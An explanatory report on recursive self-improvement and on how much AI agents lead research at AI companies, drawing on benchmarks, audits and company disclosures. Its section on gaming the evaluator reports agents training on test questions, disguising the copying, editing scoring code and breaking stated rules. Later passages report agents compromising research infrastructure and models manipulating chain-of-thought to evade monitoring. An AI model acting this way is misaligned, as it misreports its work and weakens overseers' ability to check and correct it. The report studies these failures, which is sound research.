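All these systems work on problems that people chose. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) continued training an existing model without any human-written tasks. The model writes small programming puzzles and solves them, and training adjusts its weights for both jobs. In each puzzle, the model has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that turns a given input into a given output. Running the code in Python weeds out broken puzzles and checks the answers.

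The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The reward for writing the puzzle depends on the solver's success rate *s* over several attempts:

- reward = 1 − *s*, if the solver succeeds sometimes but not always
- reward = 0, if it always or never succeeds

A puzzle scores 0.75 if the solver gets it right in two of eight attempts, but only 0.25 if it succeeds in six. The formula therefore gives the highest scores to puzzles that the model can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With this training, two 7-billion-parameter models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on average in mathematics, even though all the puzzles were about code.

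This is about as close as published systems come to setting their own goals, but it is still some way off. The researchers wrote the reward rule, chose the three kinds of puzzle and used Python to check the results. The model chooses its next exercise, but it can't decide to move on from code to learning how to explain things to children, because that would earn no reward.

Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding models in 2024. Such a model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself, and trains to produce more answers like those it scored highly. This works even for tasks with no answer key, such as writing an essay. In the original version, people still wrote the scoring instructions, so the model was applying their definition of a good answer.

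A model that grades its own work may miss its own mistakes. Chen and colleagues describe research showing that some self-rewarding methods give too much credit to mistakes the model is confident about, which reinforces them. In a self-play study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, the model's own judge went from accepting 72% of answers to accepting 94%, while the share that was actually correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, so using a different AI judge may not solve the problem.

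| System | What changes | What scores the change | What people fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Training code, and through it the weights of a separate model | The model's accuracy at predicting text | The measure and the starting scripts |
| AlphaEvolve | A program outside the system | An evaluator, usually from the user | The problem, the starting program and usually the evaluator |
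| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own harness | Coding benchmarks | The model's weights, the benchmarks, and the rules for the archive and for picking parents |
| AIDE² | A research agent's harness, including its prompts | Private scores on AI research tasks | The outer-loop agent, both models, the tasks, the budgets and the rule for keeping a rewrite |
| Absolute Zero | Training tasks and weights | Python | The reward rule, the kinds of puzzle and the use of Python as judge |
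| Self-rewarding models | Training data and weights | The model itself | The scoring instructions and the training method |

### When the evaluator changes too

The first four systems in the table improve against a fixed evaluator, and so does Absolute Zero, because its Python checks don't change during training. Self-rewarding models are a borderline case because their scoring instructions stay the same, but training changes the model that applies them. Only a system that can also change its evaluator could meet Chen and colleagues' definition of open-ended RSI.

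*What Improves, Who Drives It*, a November survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), makes a similar division using two questions. The first is what a system improves, which may be a single answer, the model, the harness, the environment it practises in or the improver itself. The second is where its feedback comes from, which may be people, the results of its actions, an AI judge or feedback that evolves as the system revises its own criteria. The answers are independent, so one system could rewrite its improver using only human feedback, while another could revise its own criteria and otherwise change only a prompt.

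Progress is hard to measure when a system changes its own evaluator, because rising scores may only mean that the test got easier. Of the 90 studies in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's audit that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 14 had systems that change their own evaluator, rubric or tests. Eight of those 14 reported no fixed outside reference to govern the changes.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine develops agents and their evaluators together, but it checks each new evaluator against fixed objective or human labels before using it. This check doesn't completely prevent evaluators from favoring the system's own work. A panel that included the system's own grader rated the system's mathematical proofs above those of a human-engineered rival, but without that grader the two scored about the same, at 4.03 and 4.08.

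In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how far one can trust them. Proof checkers come first because they accept only valid proofs, followed by running and testing code, then AI judges, and finally a model's own confidence. They observe that self-improvement has worked best with evaluators near the top, though this is a pattern across the literature rather than a measured law. The evaluators at the bottom cover the most tasks, including those no program can check, such as judging whether a research question is worth a year's work.

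### Does the improver itself get better?

A self-improving system may produce better and better agents without getting better at producing them. To show recursive self-improvement, the improved system has to make further improvements faster than the original did, on tasks that nobody tuned it on.

A rising score can't show that a new improver is better than the old one, because some systems are much easier to improve than others. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems, A and B, that both start with a score of zero. Any improver adds 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If the old improver works on A and the new one works on B, the new one looks eight times as good, even though the two are equally good.

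Their solution is a "swap test". Researchers give the old and new improvers identical copies of a system and the same budget, then compare the results on tasks that neither improver used for selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper instead compared a whole run in which the agents could change how they made modifications with one in which they couldn't. This showed that letting the improver change helped over the whole run, but the two runs soon had different agents to work on, so the comparison doesn't isolate how good the later improver was.

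Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an "ignition test" on AIDE². They took the best agent from the first 50 steps of the main run and used it to drive the outer loop, in place of the human-built agent that had produced it. Both improvers started from the same research agent and had three runs of 50 steps each. The new improver ended at an average grade of 0.780 and the human-built one at 0.782. The new improver got close to its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, so the new one may have been faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each improver had only three runs, and more would have cost too much. AIDE² had produced a better research agent, but the test gave no sign that it had produced a better improver than the one built by people at Weco.

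Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for papers posted up to 17 October 2026 that used "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 114 studies that ran and evaluated an improvement loop. In 90 of these, the researchers called their own system RSI. The table gives Chen, Zhu and Zheng's findings for those 90.

| Evidence | Studies that report it |
|---|---|
| A test on tasks that played no part in selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
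| At least two reruns of the whole loop, with the results tested beyond the development tasks | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Any comparison of improvers, among studies claiming a better improver | 23 of 26 (88%) |
| A swap test with the same starting system and budget, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

The improved version did better than the original in three of the four swap tests. In the test of a system called MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points to the starting system, while the original improver added 4.9. The fourth test had mixed results, with a self-improved improver helping when it ran on GPT-4 but not on the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. This fits the idea that a self-improvement loop needs a capable enough model to start, but it is only one experiment with old models.

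There is some evidence that AI systems can improve an improver, at least once and on narrow tasks. To support the stronger claim that these improvements compound, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over many generations and find that the improver's advantage grows.

The audit has weaknesses. An AI assistant did the first round of coding, and when a third reader settled 177 disagreements between it and an independent human coder, the reader sided with the human in 174. In the random sample that people checked, only 45% of the RSI studies tested on tasks unused for selection, and 14% tested repeated runs, so the real figures may be lower than those in the table. The search also missed work that doesn't use the phrase, and the audit could only count what the papers report. If a paper reports no swap test, readers can't tell whether the system became a better improver.

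### How agents game the evaluator

The loop keeps whatever scores well, so it keeps changes that raise the score without doing the task just as it keeps real improvements. Researchers call this reward hacking. It happens without anyone asking for it, and it becomes more likely as the task gets harder to do properly.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a realistic AI development task, post-training a small base model without human help. Each agent received the model, a benchmark, one graphics chip and ten hours. It could search the web and use any method, but it couldn't train on the test questions, alter the scoring code or submit a different model. In March 2026, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.6, whose models scored a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% with a few worked examples in the prompt, and the developers' own post-trained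 versions scored 51.1%.

An AI judge then looked for cheating and flagged 23 cases of contamination, in which test questions or material derived from them had got into the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 was flagged 12 times in 84 runs. Most often, agents trained on the test questions. Some passed the questions off as examples they had made up, and one renamed functions, which hid the copying. Other agents studied which questions their model got wrong and wrote training data that targeted those questions. Separately, one agent submitted a ready-made model after its own training kept failing.

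Some of this was unintentional. One popular dataset had its test questions in a folder labelled "train", and one agent often failed to notice. In another case, an agent acknowledged early on that it mustn't use a paid AI service to make training data, but did so several hours later. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule had dropped out of the agent's working memory by then.

The data only weakly support the connection Rank and colleagues see between capability and rule-breaking. The agent with the top score also broke the rules most, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, with 21.6%, and was never flagged. The March scores and cheating rates also come from agents that are several generations old, so they may not apply to current ones. *TrainExplorer* (2026) has since tested newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same benchmark.

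The agents worked alone, but people kept repairing the benchmark that evaluated them. In early trials, one agent edited the scoring code to inflate its results and another downloaded a finished model, so Rank and colleagues tightened the instructions and added the AI judge. *BAITBENCH* also observes that several of the benchmark's rules look like patches for earlier problems.

Better isolation helps a lot. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build other agents for mathematics, science questions and several kinds of programming. They kept the answers in a separate container the agents couldn't open, and released the password for the final test only after development had ended. An AI auditor flagged five of the roughly 117 runs for cheating, but none of the five attempts raised the final score. When Lu and colleagues withheld access the agents needed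 to do the task properly, agents broke the rules in seven of eight trials.

The challenge also tested whether agents can design harnesses as well as people do. Agents beat the human-built baseline on average in only five of 39 combinations of model and task. The better agents worked longer between checks of their score. Weaker ones tended to settle on a poor design early and then waste their time fixing small faults in it.

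Self-improvement does not necessarily increase cheating. Srikanth and colleagues asked the AIDE² agents to speed up low-level code for graphics chips, a task not used in their selection, and checked whether the gains held up when the code was used in real training. The starting agent gamed the measure in 55% of cases and the final agent in 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. No one had selected for less gaming, but the private scores may have helped, since they favoured agents whose results held up on unseen data. One rewrite also fixed a scoring script in which a single failed test had crashed the whole evaluation. The final agent still gamed the measure often enough to need close checking.

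Hiding the answers doesn't help if the evaluator measures the wrong thing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics project in which each accepted change had to pass replays, trials in new scenes and a separate held-out task. The robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The evaluator used an invisible sphere to judge whether the robot had reached an object, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. People had to repair the harness about twice for every new skill the loop accepted.

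## How much of AI companies' own research do agents lead?

The published loops run on tasks with a fixed scoring method. Inside AI companies, staff give agents whatever work they need done, from fixing a crashed training job to answering a vague question about a bad result, and often no program can score the answer. Outsiders can't observe this work, and *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released detailed figures, and both classified the work using tools from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

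### A scale from no AI to no people

Benchmark scores don't measure how much of a researcher's job AI can do. A model that can fine-tune a small network may still be very bad at coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks, but its tasks are far too broad to measure AI's share of research work. One of them is roughly "analyse problems to develop solutions involving computers".

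Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) has a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running models, analysing the results and communicating them. Epoch's researchers rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI does. Anthropic labels these automation levels AL0 to AL5. The table summarises Epoch's rubric, with invented examples about looking after a training run, one kind of work on the list.

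| Level | What AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | An engineer watches the charts and restarts the run after a crash |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups or brainstorming | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that plots the error rate, and the engineer checks the script and reads the plot |
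| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the calls | An agent searches the logs for the cause of a crash, and the engineer chooses the fix |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks an agent to keep the run healthy overnight and approves its repairs |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | Agents watch, repair and restart every run without anyone asking |

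At AL4, a person still makes the request, so for most tasks "AI-led" means that the agent chooses the method and perhaps the experiments, but not the problem. The exceptions are tasks in the "decide" phase, such as deciding which projects get computing power next quarter. An agent that led that decision would be doing something quite different from one that led the repair of a script, though both would rate AL4.

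Epoch calls its ratings "quite subjective" and warns that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over to set off an intelligence explosion. Some tasks may not matter. Human researchers write memos to summarise their findings, for instance, but AI systems might share them in other ways. If AI makes progress in a way that looks nothing like human research, a list of human tasks will not cover it.

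### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic applied the scale to its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and called the result the R&D Automation Index. Claude led about 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3, where AI does large parts of the work but a person still makes the decisions.

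IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the level of AI involvement.

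Claude is therefore grading Claude's work, and splitting the job between two copies helps a little, but they may well have the same blind spots. Both copies also rely on written records, so if an engineer rescued a failing task in an unrecorded conversation, the task would look more automated than it was. In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the figures, Park (2026) writes that outside verification would need a method shared by several companies and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators enough access to verify such figures.

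A percentage of "work" also depends on how you weight the tasks, and no weighting is neutral. Suppose a team spends 50 hours a week fixing scripts and 50 hours choosing experiments. Agents then take over the scripts, which now need only five hours of supervision. Agents lead half of the team's work if you weight tasks by the old hours, but only about 9% (5 of 55 hours) if you use the new ones. Weighting every category equally avoids this problem but counts a trivial task as much as choosing the next model's design.

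Agents' share can also rise without humans handing over any of their existing work, if an index counts work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic reports an example from April, when Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years.

The change was probably also less sudden than the jump from under 1% to 26% suggests. A task counts as AI-led only if it is rated AL4 or higher. If many tasks were already close to AL4 in February, a modest gain in reliability could have moved many of them up to it within a few months. Still, unless the ratings are badly wrong, Anthropic staff went from leading nearly all of the work to leading about three-quarters of it in half a year.

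Agents also lead some kinds of work more than others. According to Park, safety research accounted for 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D in one week in July, but 12% of the computing power used for AI-led R&D. Computing power is a poor measure of effort here, because safety research often needs much less of it than training a frontier model does.

### What supervision amounts to

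A person supervises at AL4, which can mean anything from reading every line to glancing at a summary. The index doesn't separate these, but Anthropic published some figures on oversight alongside it. About 30,000 agents were active at once on its most heavily used internal platform. In August, an automated monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions before the agents acted on them, and blocked about 0.002%. A second set of monitors reviews what agents have already done. IT之家 reports that these monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and that about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

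These 50 reviews don't include any checks engineers make on the work they asked for. AI does most of the company-wide monitoring, and people review about one in 2,000 of the transcripts it flags.

It may also get harder to monitor agents. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". CoT (chain-of-thought) monitoring means checking the reasoning a model writes out as it works for signs of misbehaviour. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports his explanation that the newest models can manipulate this reasoning and can sometimes finish complex tasks without writing any.

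### Code and finished sessions at Anthropic

Anthropic's earlier figures, from May, are about execution. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code as a preview, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have also said 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is fairly conservative, because the software that attributes lines to Claude misses some, and some of the lines Claude didn't write are also machine-generated.

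Although the code share is solid evidence of how much code Claude writes, it is poor evidence of who leads the research, because an engineer who specifies a change in detail and one who writes a single vague sentence both end up with code by Claude. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads every proposed change before it can be merged. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat site. That is useful because very good human engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed most of them.

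The success rate of Claude's coding sessions is a better measure of how much people can hand over. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer has no clear specification and isn't sure what the answer looks like, it reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic thinks a person would have needed two or three days.

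Even in that case, only the method was open-ended. The goal was clear from the start, because tens of thousands of crashing jobs obviously needed attention.

Another Claude model judged whether these sessions had succeeded. It judged from the session alone, which can include a user's complaint but not a bug that surfaces a week later. Anthropic adds that changes in workload can cause short-term swings in the success rate. Its fixed speed-up test avoids both problems, because every model gets the same job and a program does the timing and checks correctness. The speed-up on that test rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold in a year, which makes it hard to explain the rising session success by more lenient grading or easier tasks alone. But the test covers only one kind of work, which is unusually easy to measure.

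### OpenAI's "research intern"

*Research acceleration* (2026), the September post in which OpenAI announced its automated research intern, says the intern can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Earlier that year, at a conference in Seoul, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told Palazzolo, a reporter for The Information, that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

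The definition requires only that the system can do such tasks under human direction, and it doesn't set a success rate. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with the claim, since human interns need correcting too, but it makes the goal rather easy to declare met. The next goal, an automated AI researcher, is much harder. Kahn describes it as a system that could set its own research questions.

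OpenAI also reported that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Until June, total agent running time had been below total human working time. Kahn reported this as three days of "research output" for every human day, which overstates the finding because OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, and an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as a full workday.

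The median researcher was by then using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and someone at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. "Researcher" here includes infrastructure staff and project managers. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day. Spending differs so much between colleagues with the same tools that a company average can't describe how any one person works.

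### Do people at OpenAI still decide?

OpenAI writes that its staff "still set our research priorities", choose which ideas and findings deserve more work, and make the final call on scaling up, pausing or deploying a system. Its evidence includes data on how staff use agents, for which it sorted the text its coding agents produce into Epoch's categories. Every category grew between January and August, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of this text.

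Text counts can understate how much agents direct research, because a plan takes far fewer words than a program. An agent might write 50,000 words of code in a week and one sentence recommending the next experiment. If the researcher follows that recommendation, the agent has strongly influenced the direction of the work, even though planning makes up almost none of its output. The counts show what people mostly use agents for, but not how much the agents' suggestions influence the research.

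The summer's security incidents are better evidence about whether humans can pause AI development. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. In August it found signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted where staff could run it. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%.

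People were able to stop a line of work, but the allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the August drop. OpenAI thinks researchers found other uses for the chips. Managers kept control over which model the company trained, and the total amount of training in the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly changed.

### How often OpenAI's agents finish alone

In November, OpenAI followed up with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

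The rate varies widely by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen's article presents the 25% as a 75% failure rate, but these rates cover only work done without human help. An agent that needed one hint and then wrote good code would count toward the 75%.

The uneven rates matter for recursive self-improvement because, as OpenAI points out, AI capabilities advance only when all the steps of research succeed together, and a failure in any one can hold up the rest. Suppose a cycle had only two steps, one as easy for agents as monitoring and one as hard as serving code. If success on one didn't affect the other, agents would complete both unaided about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25). Real cycles have many more steps, though agents can also retry.

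OpenAI's September post explains how the company estimated success from January to July. An AI classifier searched the sessions for tasks whose real outcome it could establish. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time each would take a person. OpenAI then excluded tasks whose outcome remained uncertain and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better than they are. Agents do best when they can check their own work along the way, which they often can on tasks with clear outcomes. A literature search that may have missed something important is more likely to be labeled "uncertain" and left out of the figures.

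Changes in what people delegate could also bias the trend. For example, if agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, increasing monitoring from a fifth to half of delegated tasks would raise the overall success rate from about 36% to 52%, even though the agents hadn't improved at anything. Such a shift is plausible because use of agents for monitoring grew noticeably in 2026. Researchers also learn which requests work and stop making the others.

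There is also a bias in the other direction, because people who trust agents more give them harder work. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by length corrects for part of this, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Nobody outside the company can tell which bias is larger. Most of the improvement is probably real, since the rates for both task lengths rose by more than 20 percentage points in seven months and Anthropic's open-ended sessions improved over an overlapping period, but the exact percentages are much less reliable.

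Anthropic's 76% can't be compared with OpenAI's 35% or 46% to judge whose model is better. Anthropic sorts sessions by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI sorts tasks by how long a person would take, and a very open-ended session can still be short.

### What other companies have disclosed

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that Google has started to publish the same kind of data, drawing on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model from autumn 2026. Ramez Naam, who is sceptical of forecasts of imminent superintelligence, thinks OpenAI has set the standard for openness and Anthropic falls short of it. He calls it "irresponsible" for a company to withhold the evidence if it expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

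He has a point, given the redactions in METR's assessment. Anthropic says the redacted details could help other AI developers move faster, but it let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

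Elon Musk said that people are "less and less in the loop" at xAI, but he gave no share of work or success rate, so his remark can't be compared with these figures. Disclosure is voluntary, so a company's silence, in China or anywhere else, isn't evidence that its agents do little.

### Two readings of the same numbers

People who think recursive self-improvement is near point to the rate of change. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's measured work to leading a quarter of it in six months, and OpenAI's agents doubled their unaided success on tasks of a few hours in seven months. Todd extends the first trend to project that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027.

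Sceptics look at the level agents have reached and how reliable they are. Naam focuses on the agents' time horizon, meaning the length of task they can complete 80% of the time. Forecasters often estimate this from a model's general benchmark scores, which gives 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure for real research tasks inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google, which puts the real horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. When he uses estimates for the models that the companies' data cover, the ratios fall, but only to 33 and 41. He adds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts predict.

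His explanation is that benchmarks need tasks that a program can grade, and these are tidier than real work. That is surely part of the reason, but the 80% standard also has a large effect. OpenAI's agents finish almost half of tasks that take two to four hours, so their horizon would be around two hours at 50% reliability, compared with 12 minutes at 80%.

Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't work, because their job is to find out what does. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. An excellent human researcher might then have a short 80% horizon too. Without a human score on the same tasks, it is hard to judge how bad a 12-minute horizon is.

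An agent's reliability matters more when its work takes longer to check. Suppose an agent gets a task right 46% of the time, the task would take a person three hours, and the person has to start from scratch whenever the agent fails. If checking takes 15 minutes, delegating takes the person about 1 hour 50 minutes on average, which saves more than an hour. If checking takes two hours, delegating takes more than 3 hours 35 minutes, longer than doing the task without the agent. The break-even point is about 1 hour 23 minutes of checking. Agents with the same success rate can therefore greatly speed up research where a quick test exposes a bad result, but slow down research where someone has to redo the thinking to find the mistake.

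## Who sets the goals when agents are used outside AI research?

Most people use agents for everyday tasks, such as making a booking page or a slide deck or sending an invoice on time, rather than to build better AI. These users far outnumber AI researchers, so studies of how people and agents divide decisions can draw on hundreds of thousands of sessions.

### Coding sessions and chats

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (details such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands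 to run).

Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. The division is a little less clear in the data, where Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions. That single figure covers both choosing an approach, which people often hand over, and defining success, which matters far more in determining who sets the goal.

It also gives every decision equal weight, however important. Suppose a hairdresser asks for a booking page, and Claude decides that the page should show a calendar, send reminders and let customers cancel. Claude has made three of the four planning decisions, but there would be no page without the hairdresser's decision to ask for one.

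Users and agents share some decisions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the most common reason for Claude Code to stop and consult the user, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. In these cases, the user chooses from options that Claude has proposed.

In the coding sessions, Claude took only about 10 actions per prompt on average, such as reading a file or running a command. The average was about 8 when the user kept control of execution, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

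People also direct the AI in most ordinary chats. In the Stanford study *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026. They used a model to rate each conversation on a five-point scale, from AI acting alone to complete human control. The human led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations, while the AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%. This second share was 58.7% for making slide decks and 4.9% for personal medical guidance.

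The scale measures how involved people stay in the work, so the 18.2% isn't the share of chats in which the AI set the goal. Someone who asks for ten slides on the spring sales figures and accepts whatever comes back ranks near the bottom of the scale, but still chose the goal.

The Stanford team designed its own questions and was free to publish results that Anthropic didn't like. But it saw only totals, because Anthropic keeps the conversations private. Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The team refined its questions until the model's labels matched its own, but it checked this on only ten public conversations per question.

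Both studies leave out the uses in which people are likely to be least involved. The Stanford sample excludes Claude Code and Anthropic's other agent products. The coding study excludes sessions that run without a person at the keyboard, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. So the high human shares come partly from the choice of sample.

### How long agents work before a person steps in

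In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and then shortened a little. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks it happened partly because users trusted the agent with more. These figures are several model generations old, and the longest stretches are probably much longer now.

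Experienced users apparently stop checking Claude's every step and instead watch for problems. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

About 32% of people's interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and only 5% changed the requirements. This fits the coding study, in which people set the aim early and then mostly corrected how the agent pursued it.

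People supervised agents less on harder tasks. Among customers who build their own software on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on the most complex. Anthropic can't see everything its customers do, so a person may have checked some of the remaining work later.

### Personal agents that act unasked

In 2025, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Isa Fulford of OpenAI said that "right now every agent task is initiated by the user". In the same interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, she said that future agents should do things without being asked. OpenAI's first step toward this was a feature called Pulse. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo promised that Pulse would learn users' goals over time and that users would "always stay in control".

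OpenAI went much further with Dots, the personal agents it launched on 29 September 2026. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, keeps working after the user leaves, and can suggest or complete the next steps in a project. In its launch post, OpenAI says a dot "looks for ways to help in the background" by reading the apps its user has connected (quoted in Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved.

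The dot started that task without the tester asking. But he presumably wanted to be paid, and OpenAI had built the dot to look for such things. The dot only worked out that this invoice would help him get paid.

OpenAI also limits what dots can do alone. Their unprompted research is read-only, so a dot can look through a user's email during it but can't send any (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*). Users must approve purchases (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI is apparently testing a similar agent for programmers, which can assign itself coding tasks but needs permission to change anything outside the user's own system (Daily News, *OpenAI Tests 'Persistent Mode' for Proactive, Continuous AI Agents*).

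Approval gives the user less control than it seems, because the dot still picks what to bring up. If it finds an unsent invoice and an unanswered letter from an old friend but mentions only the invoice, the user can approve or reject the invoice but can't choose the letter. The invoice story is a single success from a launch announcement, so it's weak evidence about how often dots pick something their users care about.

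Hoeijmakers (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT Dots*, after using a dot for a few days, that the change was a move from conversations to responsibilities. This matters for goals because an agent told to "send this invoice" is finished once the invoice goes out, while one told to "look after my invoices" is never finished and has to keep deciding what the job requires.

### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues gave agents no task. They put 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and left each one there for 30 hours. A program opened each session with the word "Begin" and prompted the agent to continue each time it stopped.

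The agents did several things that nobody had suggested. They climbed hills, stacked towers and tested how far they could throw things. One spent almost an hour spelling its name in cubes and later set up a game of bowling. Another never got onto a raised platform and spent most of its time laying out pictures, including a butterfly and a sailboat.

The agents had a file describing them as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring, which might explain much of their behaviour. To check, the team ran five more agents without the file and with a shorter system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts). The range of activities showed no clear difference. Five runs are few, and counting activities from a fixed list could hide subtler changes, but the result suggests that much of the behaviour came from training. One would expect things like bowling, basketball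 and the Big Dipper from a model that learned from human writing.

The agents also persisted partly because the program kept prompting them to continue. Some answered several of these prompts with just a full stop each time and did nothing. Without the prompts, they might have stopped for good.

Agents that had spent 30 hours on the island generally beat newcomers on four later tests, such as building the tallest possible tower. Their weights hadn't changed, and the advantage came from notes they had written for themselves. When the team deleted the notes on a technique, the agents got worse at the test that needed it. So agents can learn useful skills without anyone choosing what they practise, at least in a small and simple world.

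### How many Moltbook posts did people prompt?

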